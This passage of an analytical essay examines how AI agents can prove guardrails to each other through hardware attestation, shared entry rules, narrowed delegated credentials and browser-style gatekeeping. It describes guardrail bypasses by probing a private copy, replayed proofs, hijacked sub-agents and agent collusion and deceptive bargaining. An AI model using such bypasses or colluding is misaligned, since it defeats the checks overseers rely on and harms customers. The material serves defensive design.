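proof = Sign(*m*, *d*), where *m* = Hash(wrapper) and *d* = Hash(request, response)

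The payment agent then checks that the signature traces back to the cloud provider or chip maker, that *m* matches the hash it computed from the published code, and that *d* matches the request it sent and the response it received. If all three checks succeed, the published guardrail handled this request and let this response through.

The payment agent still has to trust the hardware and the cloud provider, but it doesn't need an auditor with access to the travel company's secrets. It also doesn't have to check the proof itself. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the internet's standards for attestation separate the party that verifies a proof from the party that relies on the result. A small company could therefore leave the verification to a specialist.

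### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the protected hardware. To simulate tampering, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The checks detected every change.

Properly built cryptography should do this, so the result mainly rules out obvious mistakes in the construction. None of these attacks involved trying to break into the enclave or get a harmful response past an unaltered guardrail.

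The table shows how much the enclave slowed the agent down.

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response to a chat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact-checker | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Response to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues report an average added delay of 34%, which matches the first two rows. The average across all four rows is about 30%, and both figures are rough because the times varied so much between messages. Producing a proof took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. A person chatting with an agent would hardly mind waiting an extra second for each reply, but a 50-message exchange between two agents would take almost a minute longer.

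The server cost $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. That is about $138 a month instead of $7.50. It cost more mainly because the enclave has to hold the guardrail and all its supporting software in memory, which requires a larger machine.

Jin and colleagues suggest that customers' greater trust can outweigh this cost in markets where trust is low. They offer no sales figures or survey to support this, and six of the seven researchers work for Sahara AI, a company in this market.

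### A valid proof from an unsafe agent

The proof shows that a guardrail ran, but the agent may still be unsafe. Jin and colleagues warn developers against advertising proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. Their content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe items in a set of test conversations, so the other 46% would have passed with a valid proof. Of the items the filter passed as safe, 13% were unsafe. The fact-checker caught 81% of false statements but rejected 39% of true ones.

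A strict agent can still use a proof of this quality, though only for some requests. Suppose the payment agent tolerates a 2% risk of fraud and would put the risk of a certain booking at 3% if the travel agent had no guardrail. If the content filter's error rates also applied to fraud, it would let through 46% of fraudulent bookings and 89% of honest ones. The risk of a booking that had passed the filter would be

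(0.46 × 3%) / (0.46 × 3% + 0.89 × 97%) ≈ 1.6%

The payment agent could then accept the booking without changing its threshold. But if the initial risk were 10%, the same calculation would give 5.4%, and the agent would refuse despite the proof. This proof changes its decision only for bookings with an initial risk between 2% and about 3.8%. The quality of the guardrail matters at least as much as the proof that it ran, since a filter that caught 95% of fraud would raise the upper limit to about 27%.

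Even these figures assume that the travel company isn't trying to defeat its own guardrail. The guardrail has to be open source for the hashes to be comparable, so a dishonest developer can test messages on a private copy. If each new wording of a harmful message had an independent 46% chance of passing, at least one of four wordings would pass about 91% of the time. The developer could then send only a wording that passed, with a genuine proof. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gives its readers false advice after its developer has found a way past the guardrail.

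The hardware also doesn't measure the private agent, so an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues recommend allowing developers to add only prompts, which can't execute anything by themselves. In their experiments, the content filter's model ran on an outside service. The proof covered the program that queried this service but not the service itself, so the payment agent would have to decide whether to trust the service's answers.

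Another approach is to attest what an agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, which attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a large shared computer stay within limits derived from its authorised job. This could expose an agent that passes a content filter and then opens files its job doesn't require. It would be less useful against fraud, since a fraudulent payment and an honest one can involve the same actions.

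### Proof in both directions

With Proof-of-Guardrail, an agent proves to its user that it has a guardrail. But when agents of two companies deal with each other, both sides may want proof. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for this, called mutual attestation.

Each agent would have an identity card signed by a central registry. The card identifies the agent's developer, code, operator and setting, and limits what the agent may ever do. It also contains a public key. A trusted component outside the agent holds the matching private key and signs on the agent's behalf, so the agent can't leak the key even if someone tricks it.

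Suppose the travel agent wants to deal with the payment agent. Its signing component looks up both cards and checks that they are genuine and current. It then generates a random number that is valid for 60 seconds, signs it and sends it. The payment agent's component checks the signature against the travel agent's card and replies with a signed number of its own. If that signature is also valid, the agents open a session in which they may do only what both cards allow. The payment agent's policy can narrow this further:

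permissions = payment agent's policy ∩ travel card's limits ∩ payment card's limits

The exchange shows that each side holds the key belonging to its card, but it doesn't measure the program running at that moment. The registry checks the code's hash only when it issues the card, and storing the agent's key in an enclave is optional. A strict agent that wanted proof of a guardrail would need to add something like Jin and colleagues' system.

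InterSAGE is still a proposal. Zou and colleagues describe the identity cards and the exchange in detail, but leave formal proofs, speed tests, implementation details and attack tests to later papers. The missing proofs matter because the exchange, as published, may have a fault of the kind that formal verification is good at finding. Each agent signs a number that it chose itself, whereas normally it would sign one that the other agent had chosen. A malicious agent that had just received the travel agent's signed number might therefore be able to pass it to the bank and pose as the travel agent.

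The registry is another weakness, since anyone who stole its main key could forge cards. It would also be of little use until many companies had joined, so the first companies would have little reason to join.

Researchers have built other parts of such a system. Bodea, Misono and colleagues present Omega in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025). Omega runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine and measures the agents, models and add-ons that different companies supply. The researchers built it on AMD processors and Nvidia H100 chips and report that it performed as well as an unprotected system. They assume that a component that passes the check will behave as measured, and Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks on the hardware. For agents on different machines, *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, which lets enclaves on Intel and AMD hardware attest to each other.

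Agents in ordinary use have much less protection. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, reports a scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. All of them lacked authentication. Prakash's method for proving an agent's identity and permissions added only 0.22 milliseconds to a call, so speed is not the obstacle. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists attestation as missing from both MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents. A strict agent that insisted on proof today would therefore find few agents able to supply it.

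### After a failed or missing proof

A strict agent should treat a failed proof differently from a missing one. If the response doesn't match its hash, it has been altered, and the agent should reject it. If the guardrail's hash is unfamiliar, the other company may have installed an update. The agent can infer even less from a missing proof as long as very few agents can supply one.

Refusal is the simplest response, but it turns away honest customers, who may take their business to a less demanding bank. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes more options for a system that controls risky actions, including seeking more evidence, waiting for a person's approval and deferring the decision.

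The payment agent could also narrow the task, for example by reserving the price of the room on the card without transferring the money, and by refusing to send a refund to any other account. A thief would then gain much less. Narrowing lets a strict agent accept part of a request without raising its threshold, because the smaller task carries less risk. InterSAGE's formula allows this, since the payment agent could set a policy that lets agents without proof reserve money but not move it.

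A third option is to withhold data. *A2ABreak* (2026) points out that A2A hides an agent's internal state by design, so an agent that passes data to another can't verify what happens to it afterwards. The payment agent might send the travel agent only a confirmation number instead of the card details. It has to decide this in advance because it can't take the data back. Withholding data protects the bank's customers if the travel agent is careless, but it doesn't stop the travel agent from sending a fraudulent request.

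The payment agent could also ask a person to approve the booking. Wang distinguishes approvals that can stop an action from records reviewed only afterwards. Only the first can prevent an irreversible payment. The person also needs information that the agent lacked. Someone who sees only an amount, a card number and the word "authorised" knows no more than the agent, but someone who phones the cardholder may learn that the card is missing. If 1,000 bookings a day arrived without proof and each took two minutes to review, the bank would need about 33 hours of staff time a day. Approval is therefore more practical for large or unusual payments than for every booking that lacks proof.

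### When it pays to depend on the other side's code

Conditional cooperation is stable only if neither side can gain by abandoning it. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how access to the other side's code can make this possible. In his model, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose both submit this one:

if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect

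In the airline example with a screening cost of 300, each airline loses 300 if both screen and 600 if neither does. An airline that skips screening while its partner screens loses only 200, so normally neither screens. But if both submit Tennenholtz's program, with screening as the cooperative action, both will screen. An airline that submits anything else causes its partner not to screen, and then loses at least 600. An unconditional guarantee that the partner will screen would fail, but the program works because it makes each airline's screening depend on the other's.

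This result assumes that each player runs the program it shows, which attestation can help establish for agents. It doesn't guarantee cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against hostile opponents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection also remains stable.

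Requiring identical programs is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that a single extra comment could cause two otherwise identical programs to defect against each other. Similarly, a strict agent that accepted only one hash would reject a guardrail after a harmless update. It could avoid most of these errors by keeping a list of acceptable versions. Attesting guardrails is otherwise less demanding than Tennenholtz's test, because only the guardrail and its wrapper have to match, and the agents behind them can differ completely.

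*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies sturdier programs that respond to what the other program does. The simplest cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and cooperates only if the simulated program does. The small chance of cooperating outright prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. This method works even with large neural networks that nobody can analyse, but each side needs a copy of the other's program, which a company that keeps its agent secret would not provide.

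Judging the other side by reading its code is harder still. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 programming tournament in which this proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Comparing hashes reveals much less about an agent but rarely gives the wrong answer.

### Small developers, permissive partners and stale proofs

A demand for proof could shut out honest small developers. An extra $130 a month would hardly matter to a bank but might matter to a student whose agent has a dozen users. Strict agents could reduce this harm by offering unproven agents a narrower task instead of refusing them. Hosting companies could also put many developers' agents on one protected machine, as Omega does, and share the cost among them.

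Proof may even help some small developers, because they lack the reputation that a well-known company can rely on and have little else to offer a cautious customer. Jin and colleagues expect honest developers to win users and partners this way. But a small developer would still depend on the few companies that make or rent out the hardware, and on whoever decides which guardrails are good enough. Strict agents might make that decision as a group.

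Permissive agents can avoid the demand for proof by dealing only with one another, as excluded players in the partner-choice experiments could have done in theory. Conditional cooperation can therefore block only harmful requests that depend on something strict agents provide, such as the bank's payment in the fraudulent booking. Program equilibrium doesn't remove this limit, because it depends only on the players' own gains and losses. If two agents both profit from a fraud against someone else, neither has any reason to punish the other.

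A proof can also be stale. Jin and colleagues' main design produces a new proof for each request, but their chat demonstration left the request out of the signed data, so a dishonest developer could save a harmless "yes" with its valid proof and attach both to a different question. Even when the signed data includes the request, an old response and its proof will match again if someone repeats the request word for word. The payment agent can prevent this by putting a new random number in every request.

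Even a fresh proof doesn't show that a guardrail is still effective, because people can find ways around it without any change to its code. After someone publishes a bypass, the guardrail will still produce valid proofs. The developer can also replace the private agent behind the guardrail without changing the guardrail's hash. A strict agent therefore has to keep its list of acceptable guardrails up to date and remove any version with a known bypass, even though this will cut off honest partners that haven't yet installed the replacement.

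## Common entry rules for agents of many organisations

A bank that demands proof of a guardrail must decide which guardrails to accept, and another bank may decide differently. A travel company that deals with both would then have to meet two sets of requirements. Organisations could instead agree on one set of entry rules for every agent in a shared network. The network's safety would then depend largely on how strict those rules are and who can change them.

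### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues, in their framework for the Australian government, sort systems of agents into three tiers based on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | It knows where every agent came from | A company's internal help desk |
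| Federated governance | Several organisations, under rules they share | The rules bind both sides | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace |
| Open environment | Each organisation governs only its own | An agent checks the other side itself, or does not trust it | A personal agent that checks in for flights on the open web |

Reid and colleagues compare the federated tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

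Because the tier depends on the least governed pair, one outside agent can change it. A company may think it governs its whole customer-service system, but if a customer sends an agent to talk on their behalf, the system includes an agent the company doesn't control. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can easily overlook this.

In an open environment, an organisation can restrict what its own agent can do, or let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. The second option is a form of conditional cooperation, and it depends on registries and reputation systems that are still largely immature.

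### Conflicting incentives under shared rules

A federated system binds its organisations by contract and gives them shared infrastructure, such as message formats, identity checks and monitoring. The participants can write the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace can set them.

When the organisations' interests differ, their agents can cause harm even when each pursues the goal its principal gave it. Reid and colleagues describe three failures of this kind. The table shows some of the controls they propose and who would apply them.

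| Failure | Each organisation | Agreement | Shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive bargaining, such as claiming to have finished a job | Require a person's approval for large or irreversible deals | Define acceptable conduct, cancellation periods and a dispute process | Record agents' past conduct and verify claims such as "sufficient funds" |
| Overuse of a shared resource | None listed | Require usage limits and test the agents together | Charge for use, ration it, or pause it when the total is too high |
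| Collusion, such as pricing agents that keep prices high | Monitor agents' messages and reasoning | Require all members to monitor their agents and share the data | Look for matching price changes and suspend the agents involved |

Reid and colleagues list no control that a single organisation could apply to overuse of shared resources, because voluntary restraint doesn't work. An organisation that limits its own agents leaves more for competitors that don't. Reid and colleagues cite a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared resources such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although they could have used it sustainably.

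When agents collude, the organisations running them usually benefit at their customers' expense. Agents can collude without exchanging messages, by learning that rivals match every price cut. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models, but the study suggests that software can raise prices in real markets without explicit communication.

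A seller has little reason to look for collusion that makes it money, so Reid and colleagues want the agreement to require monitoring. But if the sellers write the agreement, they may leave that requirement out. A marketplace operator is more likely to include it, though one that takes a percentage of every sale may not mind high prices either.

Reid and colleagues analyse only what can go wrong when the people behind each agent follow the agreed rules. A real network would also have to deal with members that break them.

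Two open problems directly affect entry rules. First, vendors may adopt incompatible standards for agents' identities, and no institution is clearly responsible for making them work together. Second, no single member can test the whole system, because it can't see inside the other members' agents. Testing agents one at a time before entry would miss collusion that appears only when they interact. Reid and colleagues call for a permanent test environment where agents of different organisations can interact over long periods, but researchers are still developing the methods.

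### What Visa requires of AI agents

Payment networks have begun to admit AI agents. Visa announced in April 2026 that agents were making live purchases in the United States through its Visa Intelligent Commerce service. In other markets, companies are mostly still testing. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets had joined Visa's test programme by November, along with more than 140 participants on the merchants' side.

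Reid and colleagues classify Visa's service as an open environment because the agents shop on the open web. But a mediating party sets the terms for payment, as in the federated tier. The same agent may therefore follow strict common rules when it pays but none when it reads a shop's website.

Visa's guide for developers describes what a company must do before its agent can pay:

1. The company gives its legal name, website, location and contact details, together with a tax or business number or the details of the payment company that handles its transactions.
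2. It registers with Visa's agent registry, so that Visa can check its agent's digital signatures.
3. It connects the agent to a test system, then a certification system and finally the live network. Visa must approve each move.
4. Each customer adds a card, confirms their identity if the card issuer requires it, and normally sets up a passkey tied to their own device.
5. The customer approves an instruction describing the purchase, and the agent can then request the payment credentials.

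When an agent reaches a merchant's site, it signs its request. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a merchant that verifies the signature knows that the request is unaltered and comes from an agent Visa has approved. Visa says the signed information can also identify the product the agent is there to view or buy.

These requirements mainly concern identity and authority. The guide also mentions "compliance and security requirements" without listing them, and its entry steps include no test of what the agent refuses or how easily someone could trick it. Mastercard's scheme has a similar emphasis. It requires agents to be registered and verified before they can pay, and its framework for retailers helps them admit approved agents and block untrusted traffic.

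Checks on identity and authority can still prevent much harm. In the hotel example, the customer had found someone else's card on a train. If the card issuer sent a code to the real cardholder's phone when he tried to add the card, he would fail before any agent had to judge the booking. But if a dishonest website persuaded an approved agent to buy a worthless product that fit the customer's instruction to the agent, the signature would be valid, and the merchant could not tell from it how careful the agent was.

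Visa also lets companies called agent enablers manage onboarding and certification for many smaller providers. This makes entry easier for small developers, but the quality of the checks depends partly on the enabler, and a lax one could let in many careless agents.

### Authority that passes to other agents

An agent that has passed the entry checks may hand part of its work to a sub-agent that has not passed them. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined what four common tools for building agents do to limit the authority passed on with the work. Their standard is that an agent should be unable to exceed its authority even if an attacker fully controls its language model.

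They derive eight requirements from this standard. For example, every permission should be traceable to a person and should only become narrower as it passes from agent to agent, and a stolen credential should not work for anyone but its owner. Most importantly, software outside the model should decide whether to allow an action, because a hijacked model would approve whatever the attacker wanted.

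Three of the tools, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, enforce none of the eight requirements by default. The authorisation rules of MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, fully meet the requirement for short-lived credentials and partly meet several others, but do not narrow permissions at each handoff. A travel agent that may spend $300 and read its customer's calendar could therefore pass both permissions to a sub-agent that only needs to compare room prices. Developers can add their own limits, and none of the three is presented as an authorisation system.

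Dantuluri and Sundi ran only one of the four tools, LangGraph, with a script in place of the language model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read MCP's specification. Their ratings of MCP are inconsistent. In one table, they list partial support for replacing keys and revoking permissions, and in another they list none. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product that addresses these gaps, but they cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

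Systems in use may lack even MCP's partial protections. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. That share is lower than in the smaller scan described earlier, where every server lacked authentication, but it still leaves thousands of servers open to any agent that finds them.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and their tools. At each handoff, it issues a new credential that only the sub-agent can use, and only for its task. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked sub-agent could take an average of 1.5 actions, compared with 8,100 when it inherited all permissions. The 8,100 is the total number of actions in the simulation, so the ratio is weak evidence about real systems. The more useful result is that the number of actions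 a sub-agent could take depended on its task and did not grow with the size of the system.

The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, so speed is no reason to omit it. The researchers have not yet tested the broker with a live model or built it into the four tools, and it can't stop an agent from misusing the permissions its task requires. Still, a network could require narrower credentials for entry and check them at its own gateway, whichever tools its members used. Visa's purchase instructions already do something like this for payments.

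### Who sets the common minimum

Besides covering identity and authority, entry rules could limit how permissive an agent may be. Suppose five organisations score risk from 0 to 1 and want the network's maximum to be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. Each prefers a maximum closer to its own choice. The maximum starts at 0.8, and any member may set a stricter limit for itself.

| How the organisations decide | Maximum risk allowed |
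|---|---|
| Tightening needs everyone's consent | 0.8 |
| A majority can change the rule | 0.3 |
| The three strictest form their own network | 0.3 or lower, without the other two |

If tightening the rule needs unanimity, the most permissive organisation can block any change. In the hotel booking, by contrast, requiring every agent's consent let the strictest one stop a dangerous payment. Requiring unanimity preserves whatever happens without agreement, which is no payment in the booking and the old rule in the network. If the network had started at 0.1 and loosening needed unanimity, the strictest organisation could have kept it there.

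A majority settles on 0.3 because three organisations prefer it to anything higher, and three prefer it to anything lower. This result doesn't depend on how extreme the most permissive member is. If that member wanted 0.95 instead of 0.8, the majority would still choose 0.3.

The three strictest organisations could leave and set their own limit of 0.3. But if they also decided by majority, they would soon lower it to 0.2, the middle preference of the three. The organisation that wants 0.3 might foresee this and stay with the permissive members. To persuade it to leave, the other two could promise not to lower the limit below 0.3 without its consent.

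Votes should belong to organisations rather than agents, since an organisation can create as many agents as it likes. Yang and colleagues make a related point about systems described as secure as long as malicious agents stay below a certain share. If five of 30 agents are malicious, their share is 17%, but it rises to 44% if each of the five creates three more. Reid and colleagues suggest identity systems that reveal when several agents belong to the same principal.

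The operator of a payment network can write the rules itself. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agents' payments in April 2026. Mastercard (2026) says it is working with partners including Stripe, Coinbase and Cloudflare to set common rules for payments between machines.

An operator with this power could set a stricter or looser rule than most members want. It earns more when more agents use the network, but loses business if fraud makes people stop trusting it. Rival networks limit its choice. If one network refuses an agent and another accepts it, the agent's principal can switch to the second, and threshold arbitrage takes place between networks instead of between models.

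### When exclusion is worth its cost

The strict organisations benefit from excluding a permissive one if the harm it causes them exceeds what they earn from dealing with it. Suppose each of the two permissive organisations brings the three strict ones $100,000 of profit a year. Harmful requests from the 0.8 organisation cost them $150,000, and those from the 0.5 organisation cost them $60,000. They would gain $50,000 by excluding the 0.8 organisation but lose $40,000 by excluding the other. A limit of 0.5 would then be better for them than 0.3, even though none of them would accept that much risk in its own agents.

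The 0.5 organisation might also tighten its rules to avoid exclusion. If it moved to 0.3 and its harmful requests then cost the strict members only $20,000, they would gain $80,000 a year from dealing with it instead of $40,000. If it left, they would gain nothing. Threatening to exclude it is therefore worthwhile if it is more than 50% likely to comply. A large network can make this threat more safely than a small one because an organisation that leaves it gives up more business.

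Admitting an organisation for only some transactions may be better than excluding it. If small purchases account for half of the profit from the 0.8 organisation but only a tenth of the harm, admitting it for small purchases alone would bring the strict members $50,000 and cost them $15,000.

All these calculations leave out harm to people outside the network. Suppose the 0.5 organisation's requests also cost cardholders $70,000 a year. The strict members would still want to keep the organisation, because they don't pay for those losses. If the law made the network compensate the cardholders, keeping the organisation on its existing terms would cost the strict members $30,000 a year more than it earned them.

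### Audit, suspension and liability

An agent can change after it enters a network, so the network must keep enforcing its rules. Visa has long done this with payment service companies, which it also calls agents, although they are not AI systems. Before registering such a company, a member of Visa's network must check that it meets the required standards, and Visa requires a new review every year. If the company's validation documents expire, Visa marks it yellow in the public registry for 60 days, then red for 30, and then removes it. Visa can also remove a company at its discretion.

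Three months may be reasonable for late paperwork but too long for an AI agent, whose developer can replace its model or instructions in an afternoon. Reid and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers, which pause activity when monitoring detects a dangerous pattern. For shared resources, they advise keeping the trigger conditions secret so that agents can't learn to avoid them.

A suspension also has to reach everyone who deals with the agent. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A suspended agent could likewise complete a deal if its counterparty had checked its status only when they first made contact. Counterparties would prevent this by checking the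 agent's status again before every commitment.

Audits deter cheating only if the expected penalty is larger than the savings. Suppose a member saves $50,000 a year by switching off a required guardrail, and the penalty is a month's suspension that costs it $200,000. If an audit has a 10% chance of catching it, the expected penalty is only $20,000, so cheating pays. The network would have to raise the chance above 25% or the penalty above $500,000. The audits would also have to be unannounced, or the member could switch the guardrail back on for the day. Attestation could make this kind of cheating much easier to detect.

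Liability can also make members pay for harm to outsiders, but first someone has to establish whose agent caused it. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. Signing commits the organisation to one account of events that it can't quietly change after an accident, although that account may still be false.

A network's entry rules could serve as the standard of due care in Varian's model, since every member has agreed to them. But if following the rules protected members from liability, permissive members would have another reason to keep the rules loose. With the limit stuck at 0.8, an organisation could accept almost any request and still claim to have taken due care. A court or regulator would therefore need to set a minimum standard that members could exceed but not lower.

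## Web browsers and certificate authorities: strict gatekeepers at a chokepoint

In a shared network, the most permissive member can block stricter entry rules if every change needs its consent. A strict organisation doesn't need that consent if it controls a chokepoint, a point every request must pass through to take effect. Web browser makers have long had this control over certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, and have used it to remove several of them.

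### Any authority can vouch for any website

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site sends a certificate, a signed file in which a certificate authority states that a particular encryption key belongs to that web address. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities, called a root store. If no authority on the list vouches for the certificate, the browser shows a warning instead of the page.

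Any authority on the list can normally sign a certificate for any address. Even if a bank buys its certificate from the most careful authority, an impostor can pose as the bank with a false certificate from the least careful one. Nightingale (2011) explained in *Fraudulent ∗.google.com Certificate* that users on a compromised network could then give away their passwords or install malicious software that seems to come from a trusted site. The authorities by themselves are a weakest-link system, because an impostor needs a false certificate from only one of them.

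A website's own precautions do little to protect it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the authority Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's IP addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused them. Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk, but an authority that small can endanger as many websites as one with millions of customers.

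Suppose a browser trusts 100 authorities, each with an independent 0.5% chance per year of issuing a dangerous false certificate. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. If one of the 100 is much laxer and has a 20% chance, the overall chance rises to 51%, and removing that authority brings it back to 39%. Halving the list to 50 careful authorities would lower it to 22%. A browser maker therefore has a reason to remove lax authorities first, and then to ask whether each of the others is useful enough to justify its risk.

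### DigiNotar, 2011

On 29 August 2011, Google told Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, about a false certificate for Google's websites. It came from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that attackers had broken into. In a comment under Mozilla's notice about the certificate, an Iranian reader wrote that such certificates could lead to prison, torture or a death sentence for people in Iran.

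Mozilla permanently removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted certificate authorities that week. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons. First, DigiNotar had discovered and revoked some false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, including some for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Second, DigiNotar had confirmed more than 200 false certificates for over 20 domains, but the attackers had issued others without proper logging, so nobody knew the full number. Third, Mozilla had several reports that people were already using the certificates.

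Earlier that year, another authority, Comodo, had also issued false certificates, but it reported them immediately, and Mozilla blocked only those certificates. Treating Comodo more gently makes sense for a gatekeeper that relies on authorities to report their own faults. If Mozilla removed every authority that admitted a mistake, the others would have a strong reason to hide theirs. Some readers thought the difference unfair, and one suspected that Mozilla removed DigiNotar just because it was too small to sue.

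At first, Mozilla exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government. The government had asked for the exemption because its computer emergency team believed the attackers had not reached that part of DigiNotar's business. After auditing DigiNotar, the government withdrew this assessment, and Mozilla decided to end the exemption only days after granting it. As this case shows, a gatekeeper can come under pressure to make an exception for an important customer who may know little about the risk.

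### Symantec, Entrust and later removals

Symantec was harder to remove because its certificates made up about a third of those on the web (Loeb, 2017). According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), a public post in January 2017 drew attention to a series of questionable certificates. The resulting investigation showed that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations.

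Ryan Sleevi, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, claimed that Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates (CircleID, 2017). A certificate can break the rules without being false, so some of these may have identified their holders correctly. Symantec strongly objected to Google's action.

Removing all of Symantec's certificates at once would have broken a large part of the web, so Google removed them in phases. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the first two phases. Chrome 65 rejected certificates that Symantec's old system had issued after 1 December 2017, and Chrome 66 rejected those issued before June 2016, which Google considered the most dangerous. Google scheduled the removal of the remaining certificates for October 2018, about 21 months after the first public report. Meanwhile, Symantec chose to sell its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert,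 instead of rebuilding it.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) bases its case against Entrust on six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Under Google's policy, an authority's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of keeping it on its list of trusted authorities, and Google judged that Entrust no longer met this test. The case involved no known break-in, and Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive telling customers that the events behind the decision had "no security implications".

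Both could be right. An authority that repeatedly fails to correct small faults may handle a serious one badly, and a gatekeeper that waits for proof can act only after the harm is done. But acting sooner means an authority can be removed over a prediction about its future conduct, which is harder to dispute than an accusation that it issued a false certificate.

Google has since removed other certificate authorities. In May 2025, it announced that it would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. In 2026, Firmaprofesional said in an incident report that it would accept Google's plan to phase out one group of the company's certificates. The reason for the phase-out was a rule that authorities must keep website certificates separate from certificates for other purposes.

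| Authority | Fault, according to the browser maker | Certificates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Hid a break-in that produced an unknown number of false certificates | All, within days |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Let others issue certificates without oversight | All from its old system, in phases |
| Entrust, 2024 | Six years of compliance failures and unmet promises | New ones after 11 November 2024 |
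| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | A similar pattern of failures | New ones after 31 July 2025 |
| Firmaprofesional, 2026 | Did not keep website certificates separate | New ones after 30 September 2026 |

Over time, browsers removed certificate authorities for less dramatic faults, and the removals became less disruptive. When a browser rejects only new certificates, a website can keep its old one until it expires and then get the next from another authority.

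### Public logs

To reject only new certificates, a browser has to know when an authority issued each one, but a dishonest authority could backdate it. This problem had already come up with DigiNotar, when Firefox let users override its warning for older certificates but not for those dated after 1 July 2011. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla admitted in a comment that attackers with a more powerful kind of certificate could have forged the date, although the evidence suggested they didn't have one.

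Google now uses dates from public certificate logs instead. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* describes these logs as records that anyone can inspect and that operators can add to but not change. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which the authority can't alter. Google applied the cut-offs for Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock to each certificate's earliest timestamp.

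According to Certera, which sells certificates, browsers already warned users about unlogged certificates, and Google's policy required authorities to log every certificate from 15 June 2026. An authority that wants browsers to accept its certificates without warnings therefore has to log them publicly, including any it issued by mistake.

The logs protect people only if somebody reads them. CyberInsider reports that Fina issued three of the certificates for Cloudflare's address in May 2025, but that a security researcher, Youfu Zhang, first reported them publicly in September, about four months later.

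### Why browser makers could act

An impostor can use a false certificate only if the victim's browser accepts it. Every connection passes through the browser, so the browser's maker can reject a certificate authority without the consent of that authority, other authorities or the website.

Browser makers also have a good deal of evidence, including the logs and the reports that authorities publish on their own failures. Wilson (2026), in *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, examined 141 such reports from only two months. Most of the problems came from poor preparation of compliance information or from automated systems that did not fully apply the rules, and few came from recklessness. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, told authorities that Google also runs its own monitoring system. Six years of bad reports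 can let a browser maker recognise a pattern in what might otherwise look like isolated accidents.

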